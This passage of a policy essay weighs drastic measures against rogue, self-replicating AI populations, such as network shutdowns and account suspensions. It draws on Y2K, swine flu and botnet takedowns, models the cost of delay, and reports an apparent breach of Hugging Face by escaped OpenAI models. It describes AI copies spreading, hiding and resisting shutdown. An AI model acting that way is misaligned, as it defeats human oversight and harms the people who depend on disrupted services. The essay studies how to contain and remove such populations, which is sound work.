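The bills would apply to companies that develop or run a model, and only the Kill Switch Act and the Frontier Act would let officials order a company to stop. None of the descriptions of these bills mentions the broader measures of closing a shared data centre or cutting off a network. Voters and legislators who approve a kill switch have therefore mostly approved costs that fall on AI companies and their customers.

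### Not knowing who is attacking

Officials willing to order drastic measures would still have to agree on what they were fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise, Robot Insurgency. Participants played the US president's most senior national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents and had to recommend a response.

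Participants who suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI recommended very different, incompatible responses. If China was responsible, the government might threaten retaliation and cut links with Chinese networks. If AI agents were acting on their own, the government would need Chinese officials to help find and remove copies on Chinese servers, and a threat would make that help less likely. A mistaken accusation could also cause a war in addition to the outage.

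A government that first blamed terrorists and then, days later, an AI would find it hard to persuade people to stay offline for several more days. Owners of healthy-looking trees in Florida and Apulia had similar doubts when officials ordered the trees cut down to contain plant disease.

Many participants thought existing capabilities would be inadequate, and that if a rogue AI really had caused the attack, its spread might make an effective response nearly impossible. They asked for faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis. Four runs of a role-playing exercise can't predict what a real government would do, and the players didn't have to live with an outage or face voters afterwards. But the confusion over blame seems realistic, since OpenAI didn't announce its models' role in the Hugging Face breach until five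 days after the breach became public.

A plan could list the measures that make sense whoever is attacking, such as cancelling stolen logins, isolating captured servers and moving hospitals onto backup systems. Officials could start on those at once, while investigators worked out whether to ask Beijing for help or call the Pentagon.

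## Visible costs and harms that never happen

Officials may struggle to show that a drastic measure was worth the disruption, even if it was sensible and people cooperated. Suppose a week-long network shutdown stops a rogue AI population while it is still small. Reporters can interview shopkeepers who went bankrupt and patients whose operations were postponed, but nobody knows whom the AIs would have harmed. A shutdown that worked perfectly could therefore look like one ordered for no reason, a problem often called the preparedness paradox.

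The idea goes back at least to 1850, when the French economist Frédéric Bastiat distinguished the immediate effects of a policy from those that only a careful observer foresees. In his best-known example, from *What is Seen and What is Not Seen*, a boy breaks a shopkeeper's window and the neighbours point out that the damage gives the glazier work. They see the money the glazier earns but not the shoes the shopkeeper would have bought with it.

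Bastiat was mainly warning about government spending, where the benefits are visible and the costs are hidden. With drastic measures against AI it is usually the reverse, although some of the costs are hidden too. For example, a count of suspended accounts leaves out a trader who never opens an online shop because she fails an identity check.

### Votes for relief, none for prevention

The best-known evidence that voters overlook prevented harm is Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They compared how US counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with the federal disaster money each county received in the three years before each election. Relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, averaged $3.05 billion a year. Preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning, averaged $195 million. They controlled for each county's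 usual vote and for national swings, so they mostly measured how votes shifted when spending in a county changed.

Raising a county's relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although it seems to have saved much more than it cost. A 1 per cent increase, about $6.7 million, was associated with roughly $49 million less disaster damage over the next four years, or more than $7 saved per dollar. Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15 per dollar when later years are included, allowing for interest and for flood defences wearing out. The next dollar would probably save less than this average, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

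They list several reasons why voters might ignore preparedness, and could test only some of them.

| Possible reason | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voters prefer money paid to them personally | Relief paid to individuals against shared relief, such as clearing debris | Only payments to individuals won votes |
| The benefits arrive under a later president | Projects started and finished in one term | Still no reward |
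| Voters remember only recent spending | Spending in the year before the election | Similar results |
| Voters don't notice the projects | Whether larger projects won votes | They did not, but media coverage went unmeasured |
| Voters can't see what would have happened otherwise | Nothing | Unknown |

The study shows that voters don't reward prevention, but it doesn't show that this is because prevented harm is invisible. Clearing debris is easy to see, and it won no votes either. If voters responded to rogue AI in the same way, a government would win more votes by letting a population of rogue AIs spread and then compensating the victims than by stopping it early.

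Attention to prevention can also fade quickly. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there called flood protection the top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but that probably doesn't explain such a large drop.

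### Blame for acting and for doing nothing

Psychologists have found that many people judge harm caused by an action more harshly than equal harm caused by inaction, a tendency called omission bias. In a 1990 experiment, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the disease but kill some children. Many refused the vaccine unless its death rate was well below 10 in 10,000, although any lower rate would have saved lives. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb later argued that the design of such experiments exaggerated the bias, and that the bias plays little part in real vaccination decisions.

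In a related 1991 experiment, Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron studied how people assign blame. Participants read about a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill from an ingredient the opponent can't tolerate. In one version he recommends a dish that contains it, and in another he says nothing when the opponent orders the dish. Many participants judged the recommendation worse, although the intention and the result were the same. By the same reasoning, people might blame an official more for ten deaths during a shutdown she ordered than for ten deaths caused by an AI she failed to stop. However, the experiment used short invented stories, and voters might be less forgiving of inaction by an official whose job was to act.

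### The epidemic that never came

In early 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a swine flu virus that scientists linked to the 1918 pandemic. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* cites an estimate that that pandemic killed 546,000 Americans. Tests showed that about 200 soldiers had caught the 1976 virus, and *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* describes the disease as mild apart from one or two deaths. Almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to the virus.

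The government decided within weeks to offer a swine flu vaccine to the whole population. According to Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, it hurried because manufacturers had just finished that year's batch of flu vaccine. They grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs, and if they had slaughtered their roosters as usual, they could not have resumed production for months. One member of the government's advisory committee wanted to make the vaccine but store it. Officials rejected similar caution in a memo to the health secretary, writing that the administration could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

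Vaccination began that autumn, and early on three elderly people died after getting their shots at the same clinic. Investigators found no link to the vaccine, but the deaths caused a press frenzy. Some people were bound to die soon after vaccination by coincidence, since nearly 7,000 of any 40 million Americans die in an ordinary week. During a shutdown, people could similarly blame the government for deaths that would have happened anyway.

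A more serious problem was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and sometimes death. More vaccinated people seemed to develop it than expected, and later estimates put the excess at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases. Officials stopped the programme on December 16, when more than 40 million people had been vaccinated and there was no sign of the virus spreading. The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, later dismissed David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Sencer and Millar defend the decision to vaccinate, so their account is partly a defence of their own work.

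There would almost certainly have been no pandemic even without the vaccinations, because the virus had not spread widely before they started. The original decision to vaccinate could still have been right. If officials had seen a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic as deadly as 1918, and the vaccine would have halved the deaths, vaccinating everyone would have saved about 5,500 lives on average. By December, after months with no spread, the chance might have been closer to 1 in 10,000. Vaccinating everyone would then have saved about 27 lives on average, so stopping made sense.

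Storing the vaccine would have avoided the cases of paralysis, but a pandemic could have spread much faster than people could be vaccinated. The programme vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks, and at that rate, reaching everyone in the country would have taken about 11 months. Officials facing a rogue AI could more easily prepare an order and wait, because a company that has rehearsed can disconnect a server in minutes.

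### What the year-2000 repairs prevented

Older software often stored years as two digits, so programmers feared that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and that payrolls, power stations and aircraft would fail. Organisations spent years checking and repairing their systems. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts US spending at about $100 billion. The date change caused hundreds of faults, including delayed payments from Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, but no serious disruption. The committee judged the effort justified.

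The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted and that organisations should usually have fixed faults as they appeared. His best evidence comes from countries and businesses that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and British and American authorities treated the country as badly unprepared, yet it had no major failures. Many small businesses that had made no repairs also had little trouble.

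The Senate committee admitted that the calm abroad was surprising and offered several explanations. Countries that started late could copy American tools and methods, multinational companies repaired systems in the countries where they operated, and some organisations set their clocks back. Firms also had little reason to report failures they could fix quietly. In the Deseret News article *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Senator Bob Bennett, the committee's chairman, said there had been more problems overseas than the press reported.

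Quiggin replied that if late starters could benefit so cheaply from other countries' work, Australia should have done the same instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion. Not every country could have done this, since some had to develop the tools. He also pointed out that no critical system had failed in 1999, when many organisations' accounts already ran into 2000. But some of those systems had probably been repaired by then, so their reliability is weaker evidence than Italy's experience.

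Quiggin and the programmers who made the Y2K repairs disagree less than their arguments suggest. A software engineer who worked on medical laboratory systems told Quiggin that the engineer's team had found faults that would have affected pathology services for millions of patients. Quiggin agrees that systems like these needed repair, but he objects to checking microwave ovens and selling small firms emergency upgrades. Nobody has measured how much of the $100 billion went to each kind of work, so the total can't be called either a success or a waste.

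Better measurement beforehand might have saved some of the money spent on preparing for Y2K. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into machinery to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower, but by then organisations had already done most of the work.

### When overreacting is the safe choice

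Officials dealing with the year-2000 problem had reason to do too much. As Quiggin explains, a manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for saving money and a lot of blame if something broke, while one who recommended checking everything could claim success as long as nothing broke. Healy and Malhotra found the opposite incentive for disaster preparedness, which presidents could neglect without losing votes.

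The difference probably comes from who could be blamed, and when. Everyone knew when the software might fail and which manager was responsible for it, and the costs were spread across thousands of budgets. A hurricane, however, might not arrive until another president was in office. For a rogue AI, the incentives would depend on the measure. Officials might impose too many identity checks because each burdens many people only slightly, but they might wait too long to order a shutdown because it has identifiable victims. An official whom the public already blamed for missing the warning signs might instead order a shutdown mainly to protect her reputation.

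### The case against counting unseen harm

A claim to have prevented a disaster is hard to check, especially if the disaster was never going to happen. Organisations that carried out the year-2000 work also wrote much of the official assessment of it. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) called the work "a uniquely successful experience in international cooperation". Quiggin points out that the Australian government's final report was 17 pages long and did not weigh costs against benefits. A government that shut down a network to stop a rogue AI could similarly claim to have prevented a takeover of the entire internet, and nobody outside the government could disprove it.

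A quiet aftermath is very weak evidence that a measure succeeded. Suppose officials thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a rogue population was spreading, and an 80 per cent chance that their measure would stop it if so. They would then have expected an 8 per cent chance of stopping a real population and a 90 per cent chance that there was no population to stop. If nothing bad happens, one of these must be true, and the chance that the threat was real falls from 10 to about 8 per cent. If the measure was certain to work, a quiet aftermath wouldn't change that chance at all.

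False alarms can also make the next warning less effective. The swine flu programme damaged health authorities' credibility, according to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), an inquiry that Califano commissioned. In a 2009 study, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that US tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher where that share was one standard deviation higher.

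Repeated false alarms can undermine the argument that officials should act on a 1 per cent warning. In the earlier calculation, a shutdown on such a warning was worth twice its cost. If each false alarm made people a little less cooperative and cut the expected benefit by 5 per cent, the shutdown would no longer be worth its cost after 14 false alarms. With 1 per cent warnings, officials should expect about 99 false alarms for each real one, so a rule that justifies a single shutdown can fail as a policy.

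### Making prevented harm checkable

Claims about prevented harm are easier to test if officials write down what they expect to find before they act. For example, officials ordering a mass suspension might predict that within a week investigators will find at least 500 machines running the same model, and that the number of machines was growing by more than 10 per cent a day before the suspension. If investigators find only 20 unrelated machines, the warning was probably wrong. Officials could deposit the predictions with a court or an independent auditor and release them later, because publishing them immediately could help the agents hide.

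Officials also need fixed dates for reconsidering the order. In *Reflections*, a chapter of their swine flu report, Neustadt and Fineberg begin with the need for programme review. They discuss a recommendation by the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, that officials acting on thin evidence should set points for formal reassessment. At the end of the summer of 1976, officials could have reviewed whether vaccinating everyone was still justified after months without any spread.

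Setting criteria in advance doesn't prevent every problem, as the 2009 swine flu pandemic showed. Inside Story describes two Canadian doctors' complaint that the World Health Organization had dropped severe disease from its definition of a pandemic shortly before a virus appeared that fitted the new definition. They also blamed the overreaction on rigid adherence to existing plans. Officials should therefore explain any change to their criteria publicly, and set criteria for ending measures as well as starting them.

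Records of activity, such as logs and payments, would be the strongest evidence that a rogue population existed. They could show how many copies were running, how fast they were spreading and what they were trying to do. But a hurried clean-up could destroy this evidence, because wiping a captured machine also erases the copy and its records. Investigators could first save disk images from a sample of machines. They might also run captured copies on machines with no outside connection to see whether the copies would have spread. That would need great care, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also been in a test that was supposed to be sealed.

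Comparing places that acted with places that did not would show whether the measure worked. Cloud companies and countries would rarely act at the same moment, so officials could make this comparison by recording when each one started. If two networks each began with 1,000 copies of the AI, and the number doubled in three days on the one that did nothing and halved on the one that acted, they would have 2,000 and 500 copies. But copies driven out of one network might move to the other and exaggerate the difference. Comparisons of year-2000 computer repairs had the opposite bias, because countries that did little benefited from the work of those that did a lot.

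Delaying the measure in randomly chosen networks would give a cleaner comparison, but in this example it would also let 1,000 extra copies appear in the delayed network. Officials could learn something similar at less risk by reconnecting networks in random order when the measure ends and watching whether copies reappear.

Investigators should not answer to whoever ordered the measure. It helped Califano's inquiry that his administration had not started the vaccination programme. An independent inquiry also needs to choose what to examine. METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face breach covered only the dates that OpenAI had set.

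Even a good inquiry could not establish how much harm the rogue AI copies would have done without a shutdown. Investigators could learn from records that the copies were multiplying and that the shutdown stopped them, but not whether growth would have ended by itself at 10,000 copies or 10 million. They could put a rough upper limit on the number of copies by counting the unpatched machines the copies had not yet reached and estimating how much money the copies could have earned or stolen to rent more.

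## Whether reluctance lets rogue populations entrench

Hesitating over a shutdown does little harm if officials can order the same shutdown later with about the same collateral damage. Advocates of early action predict that delay will instead lead to entrenchment, where removing a rogue population would do more damage than anyone will accept.

Those who think reluctance lets rogue populations entrench argue that rogue AI copies at first do about as much damage as an ordinary criminal gang, so nobody will close a data centre or freeze thousands of accounts to stop them. By the time the damage is obvious, removing the copies would disrupt services millions of people need. Officials who rejected the earlier measures as too disruptive must then accept much more disruption or leave the population in place.

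The argument holds only if officials could have removed the copies at the start. If they never had the technical means, being more willing to act would have made no difference.

### A point of no return

In its 2024 threat model, METR judged hidden clusters of copies impractical to shut down and found no decisive barrier to a rogue population growing until it did the work of thousands or even millions of people. But METR's staff disagreed about how important the threat was, and finding no decisive barrier on paper is weak evidence about what would happen once police, banks and cloud companies tried to stop the growth.

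Segerie (2024), who works at a French AI safety centre, thinks in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that the world is approaching "a point of no return". He expects the number of copies of a rogue AI to level off, but fears that an AI able to pay for itself would persist like an endemic virus, because one surviving copy is enough to start again. He argues that shutting down the internet would gradually starve cities, and that dormant copies would survive it anyway. If an AI could also adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown, he gives a 60 per cent chance of an irreversible process that ends in a gradual loss of control.

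He is less worried about early versions, which he expects to be "very dumb" and stoppable if they disrupt society too much. His point of no return therefore depends on both how many copies there are and how well they adapt. *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes a similar argument but cites METR and Segerie for it, so it adds little independent support.

One critic replied to Segerie that rogue AIs would live at the fringes of society, constantly fighting off attempts to shut them down. The critic argued that to stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would attract the police.

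Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed that rogue replication was not a compelling threat by itself. He worried mainly that if the world tried to slow AI development, rogue AIs might overtake the companies that had slowed down. The critic answered that governments able to coordinate a slowdown could also restrict rogue agents' access to computing power. Greenblatt accepted that this would reduce the risk, but expected cutting the agents off completely to be considerably harder than the slowdown itself. He suggested that powerful AIs in the wild might make a serious slowdown 20 per cent less likely to work.

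Another participant thought the world could deny rogue agents most of the supply of AI chips and that the agents' position would worsen over time, but that shutting them all down might be hard even with a concerted effort.

Segerie and several of his critics accept that some copies of a rogue AI might survive, and they disagree mostly about how much damage a small population could do. Societies already live with criminal networks that nobody can fully remove. A small AI population might be tolerable in the same way, unless it kept improving.

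The Rogue Replication Timeline, a scenario that builds on the forecast *AI 2027*, already looks too fast. In it, rogue AIs appear in mid-2026 and reach about 100,000 copies by November. Nobody has publicly documented even one self-sustaining population. Hidden copies could exist, but 100,000 of them, most trying to earn money, would probably have left traces.

### What a delay costs

A simple model can illustrate how long officials can reasonably deliberate, though nobody has measured any of the quantities in it. Suppose a broad measure to remove the population would cost C today, including the harm to bystanders, and that this cost doubles every d days. The threat is real with probability p, and the measure works with probability s. If officials wait t days, investigators will have settled whether the threat is real, and officials will remove the population only if it is.

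Officials who wait should expect to pay p × 2^(t/d) × C. Officials who act now pay C for certain. If the threat is real and the measure fails, they also pay the later price, which adds p × (1 − s) × 2^(t/d) × C on average. Acting now is therefore cheaper when

p × s × 2^(t/d) > 1.

Suppose the threat has a 10 per cent chance of being real, the measure is certain to work, and the cost of removal doubles every week. The cost rises tenfold in about 23 days, so acting now is cheaper only if the investigation would take longer than that. If the measure has an even chance of working, the cost has to rise twentyfold, which takes about 30 days.

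The table gives the break-even length of an investigation, in days, for a measure that is certain to work. Halving the measure's chance of success adds one doubling time to each figure.

| Chance that the threat is real | Cost doubles every 3 days | Every 7 days | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 20 | 47 | 199 |
| 10 per cent | 10 | 23 | 100 |
| 50 per cent | 3 | 7 | 30 |

Faster investigation can therefore substitute for a drastic measure. Suppose a rogue population doubles every week and a warning has a 10 per cent chance of being right. Officials are better off acting at once if confirming the outbreak would take five weeks, but they can wait if it would take two.

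Nearly eight weeks passed between the warning that OpenAI missed in late May 2026 and its announcement that its models were behind the Hugging Face breach. If the cost of stopping a population had doubled every week, it would have risen about 200-fold in that time. On that assumption, even a 1 per cent suspicion in May would have justified stopping the tests. Stopping them would not have harmed outsiders, so the example supports acting early but is not evidence for broad measures.

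The model assumes that officials always remove the population eventually, but an entrenched population is never removed. Suppose people will accept a removal that costs up to 50 times C. If the cost doubles every week, it passes that limit after about 40 days, and people then have to live with the harm the population does. If that harm is also 50 times C, refusing removal after day 40 adds little to the loss, because removal would cost more than the harm. If the harm is 1,000 times C, as in the earlier example, people are accepting a loss of 1,000 times C to avoid one of 50 times C. If the warning has a 10 per cent chance of being right, the expected loss from waiting then rises from 5 times C to 100 times C.

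A rogue AI population can become entrenched without anyone making a mistake. Reluctance makes things worse only when people reject measures that would do less harm than they prevent. To tell whether they are doing this, people would need to estimate the harm prevented, which is the figure experts disagree about most.

### When waiting is cheaper

The result changes a great deal if growth levels off. If the cost of removal stops rising at eight times C, waiting after a 10 per cent warning costs at most 0.8 times C on average, so acting now never has the lower expected cost, however long the investigation takes. For acting now to have the lower expected cost, the ceiling would have to be above 10 times C for a measure that is certain to work, and above 20 times C for one that works half the time.

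Competition from legal AI probably limits how large a rogue population can grow. A copy that works for money has to charge more than its computing costs, while companies running AI legally, with bulk discounts and proper data centres, push prices down towards those costs. The more cheap legal AI there is, the less a rogue copy can earn. Copies that steal their computing power avoid this particular limit.

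*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) proposes that collaboration between agents creates a population threshold for takeoff. If that is right, some small populations would die out without any drastic measure, which favours waiting. But an early measure would only need to remove enough copies to push the number below the threshold, which favours acting while the population is still close to it.

Waiting can also make removal more precise. If growth doubles the harm to bystanders every week, but investigators learn enough to halve it every two weeks, the harm doubles every two weeks instead. For a warning with a 10 per cent chance of being right, the longest investigation worth doing then rises from 23 days to 47. If investigators could halve the harm every week, it would stay level, and officials would do better to wait whenever they were unsure. Investigators would probably make the fastest progress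 at the start, when they can learn something new from each captured copy.

Acting early can also wear out public patience. If officials act on warnings that have a 10 per cent chance of being real, nine in ten of their measures will respond to false alarms. If each false alarm leads to a later loss of cooperation equivalent to half of C, the break-even investigation lengthens modestly, from 23 days to 27. A false alarm might also halve the largest loss that people will accept next time, from 50 times C to 25. With weekly doubling, the next population would then become entrenched after 33 days instead of 40.

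These calculations compare a broad measure now with removal later, but officials can also act narrowly now. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, their number doubles every week, and investigators can remove 150 a day. The investigators would clear the population in under two weeks. If they started a week later, they would face 2,000 copies adding about 200 a day, and would never catch up. In this example, starting a week earlier is enough to win the race between new copies and removals that Qu and colleagues describe, without any broad measure. The harm from delay is therefore a strong reason to act quickly, but it supports broad measures only where officials can't identify enough copies to remove them one at a time.

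### Conficker

Malware is the closest available test, because it copies itself onto strangers' machines and people have tried to remove it for decades. Conficker, a worm that infects Windows computers, appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw that Microsoft had just patched. In January 2009, a third of machines still lacked the patch.

Microsoft, antivirus companies and the organisations that manage domain names took the worm seriously. Within about three months of its appearance, they had formed a working group against it, and Microsoft had offered a $250,000 reward for information about its authors. Infected machines looked for instructions at domain names that changed every day, so the group registered or blocked the names first. This largely succeeded in cutting the authors off, but small errors in March 2009 let them reach some of the machines, and a program installed through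 the botnet sold fake antivirus software to nearly a million people.

The working group contained Conficker but did not eradicate it. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the campaign, puts the number of infected systems above seven million in late October 2009. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the group's intervention. They used records of infected machines trying to contact the blocked domains. Because the attackers had abandoned the botnet, changes in its size mostly reflected clean-up.

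In the median country, infections fell by 37 per cent a year. At that rate, a million infected machines would take about 15 years to fall to a thousand. Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and helped the owners clean them. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in countries with these centres. In many countries, infections fell more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, which most infected machines ran, so the owners of infected machines seem to have been slower than average to upgrade.

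Reluctance explains much of this, but not the kind that advocates of early action describe. They expect people to refuse highly disruptive measures while the population is small, whereas owners and internet providers neglected fairly simple ones against Conficker when its population was already large. Microsoft distributed a free removal tool, and providers could contact infected customers or quarantine their machines. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers repeatedly ignored the notices and that others were reinfected soon after removing the worm. Some providers may also have decided that a botnet no one controlled was not worth the expense.

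That decision was understandable, and disconnecting seven million computers to finish the job would have been hard to defend. But it had a drawback, because computers left open to an old threat are often open to new ones. About 15 per cent of the addresses that the researchers found in GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's records. The overlap was still large, at 6 per cent, when they compared the two botnets day by day.

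Technical difficulty explains more of the persistence in factories and power plants. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) reports that security teams commonly find between 10 and 70 different worms when they first monitor old industrial networks. Many of the computers are too old to run modern protection. They are also essential, so operators can't take them out of production soon, and the post calls them "too dangerous and costly to remove". Some clean-ups have gone so badly that they almost closed the business.

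These industrial systems come close to the definition of entrenchment, because removing the infection costs more than the owners will pay. This has little to do with the number of infected machines, since one infected computer that controls a production line can be harder to clean than a thousand laptops. If rogue AI copies reached such machines early, removing them could be very expensive even while the population was small, so population growth would be a poor guide to when the opportunity to remove them closes.

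Conficker's spread also supports the idea of a ceiling. Infections peaked earlier in countries where the worm had grown faster, which suggests that it ran out of vulnerable machines. Peaks were much lower in richer, more computerised countries and in those with less unlicensed software. Together, these two factors explained 78 per cent of the variation between countries after adjusting for Windows version. Users of unlicensed software often turned off automatic updates. Ordinary maintenance seems to have limited the worm more than special campaigns did, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience.

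The comparison has an important weakness, because Conficker's machines needed instructions that never came, while a rogue AI copy would not need any. CyberScoop reported in 2017 that the worm did not steal or destroy data, so owners had little reason to hurry. Surviving copies of a rogue AI could do damage or change their methods. That would give owners more reason to clean their machines, but it would also make missing a few machines much more serious.

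### Emotet

The Emotet botnet came back after police had removed it. It began in 2014 as a program that stole bank logins, and its operators later sold access to infected computers to other criminals. German police began investigating it in 2018. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over Emotet's servers, and the US Justice Department put the number of infected computers at more than 1.6 million. Police then used those servers to send infected machines a program that uninstalled Emotet on April 25. That November, machines infected by another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of Emotet.

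It is hard to blame officials' reluctance for Emotet's return, because they took the forceful step of changing software on strangers' computers in many countries without asking each owner, though they changed only infected machines. The earlier delay is harder to judge. Emotet had been running for almost seven years before the takedown, and a quicker operation would have spared many victims. But police had to map the servers before they could seize them together, so much of the wait was probably necessary.

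Emotet returned because people outside police custody still had its code and another criminal network supplied infected machines. Cleaning every computer would not have solved either problem. The takedown was still useful because it interrupted Emotet for almost ten months.

A rogue AI's weights are the equivalent of Emotet's code. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if a developer released the weights of a dangerous model that could run on unmonitored computers, it could become effectively impossible to prevent people from running it. If only a limited group had received the weights, authorities might stop them spreading further, but it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

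If the weights are public, much of the case against hesitation no longer applies, because anyone with a suitable computer could restart the population however quickly officials removed it. Early removal would still prevent damage in the meantime, but the point of no return would have come when the weights were released. Delay matters more when one escaped model holds the only copies outside its developer, because a quick response might recover all of them.

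Researchers studying Mozi, a botnet of internet-connected devices, found that a significant fraction of it was still active nearly two years after its takedown. Owners rarely update household devices like these, and many don't know that theirs is infected. The TV boxes that Anthropic's researchers tested could probably hold a small AI for just as long.

Neither Conficker nor Emotet tests the central claim directly, because officials never proposed a measure against either that would have done bystanders much harm. The campaigns against citrus canker and *Xylella* come closer, but it is unclear how much the court delays changed either outcome.

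### Officials who are willing but lack the power

Removal can also fail because nobody has the authority to order it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that once a self-sustaining population has spread across an open network of many organisations, no single party can enforce a shutdown everywhere. *How do you shut down an escaped model?* describes a similar problem at a single cloud company. If someone called Amazon to report a rogue AI on one of its servers, the staff might not believe the caller. Even if they did, they might doubt their legal right to stop the AI, especially if it was cooperating with the customer who rented the server.

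Amazon can probably suspend a rogue AI's account if the AI is hacking other companies or has paid with stolen money. It would have a weaker case against an AI that was paying its bills and breaking no rules. A careful company might wait for a court order, and outsiders would see the delay as reluctance.

Copies abroad make the problem worse. Gruetzemacher notes that a loss of control could begin in one country, but entrenchment would be global. Removing the foreign copies would require international cooperation or one government acting inside another's territory without permission. In the earlier example of weekly doubling, a month spent negotiating access to foreign servers would raise the cost of removal about 20-fold, even if every government wanted the copies gone.

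The right remedy depends on what is preventing the shutdown of rogue copies. If people won't accept the disruption, less disruptive shutdowns would help, and so would better evidence of the harm the copies cause. If officials lack authority, they need laws and agreements that specify who can stop a copy and on what evidence. Neither kind of remedy would help much if investigators can't find the copies or if the weights are already public.

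Gruetzemacher distinguishes "extremely costly" recoveries from "impossible" ones and treats the boundary between them as movable. He wants security engineers to build in physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around, such as machines that refuse to act without cryptographic authorisation, or power supplies that people can shut off by hand. Removal would still be costly, but these limits could keep it possible for longer.
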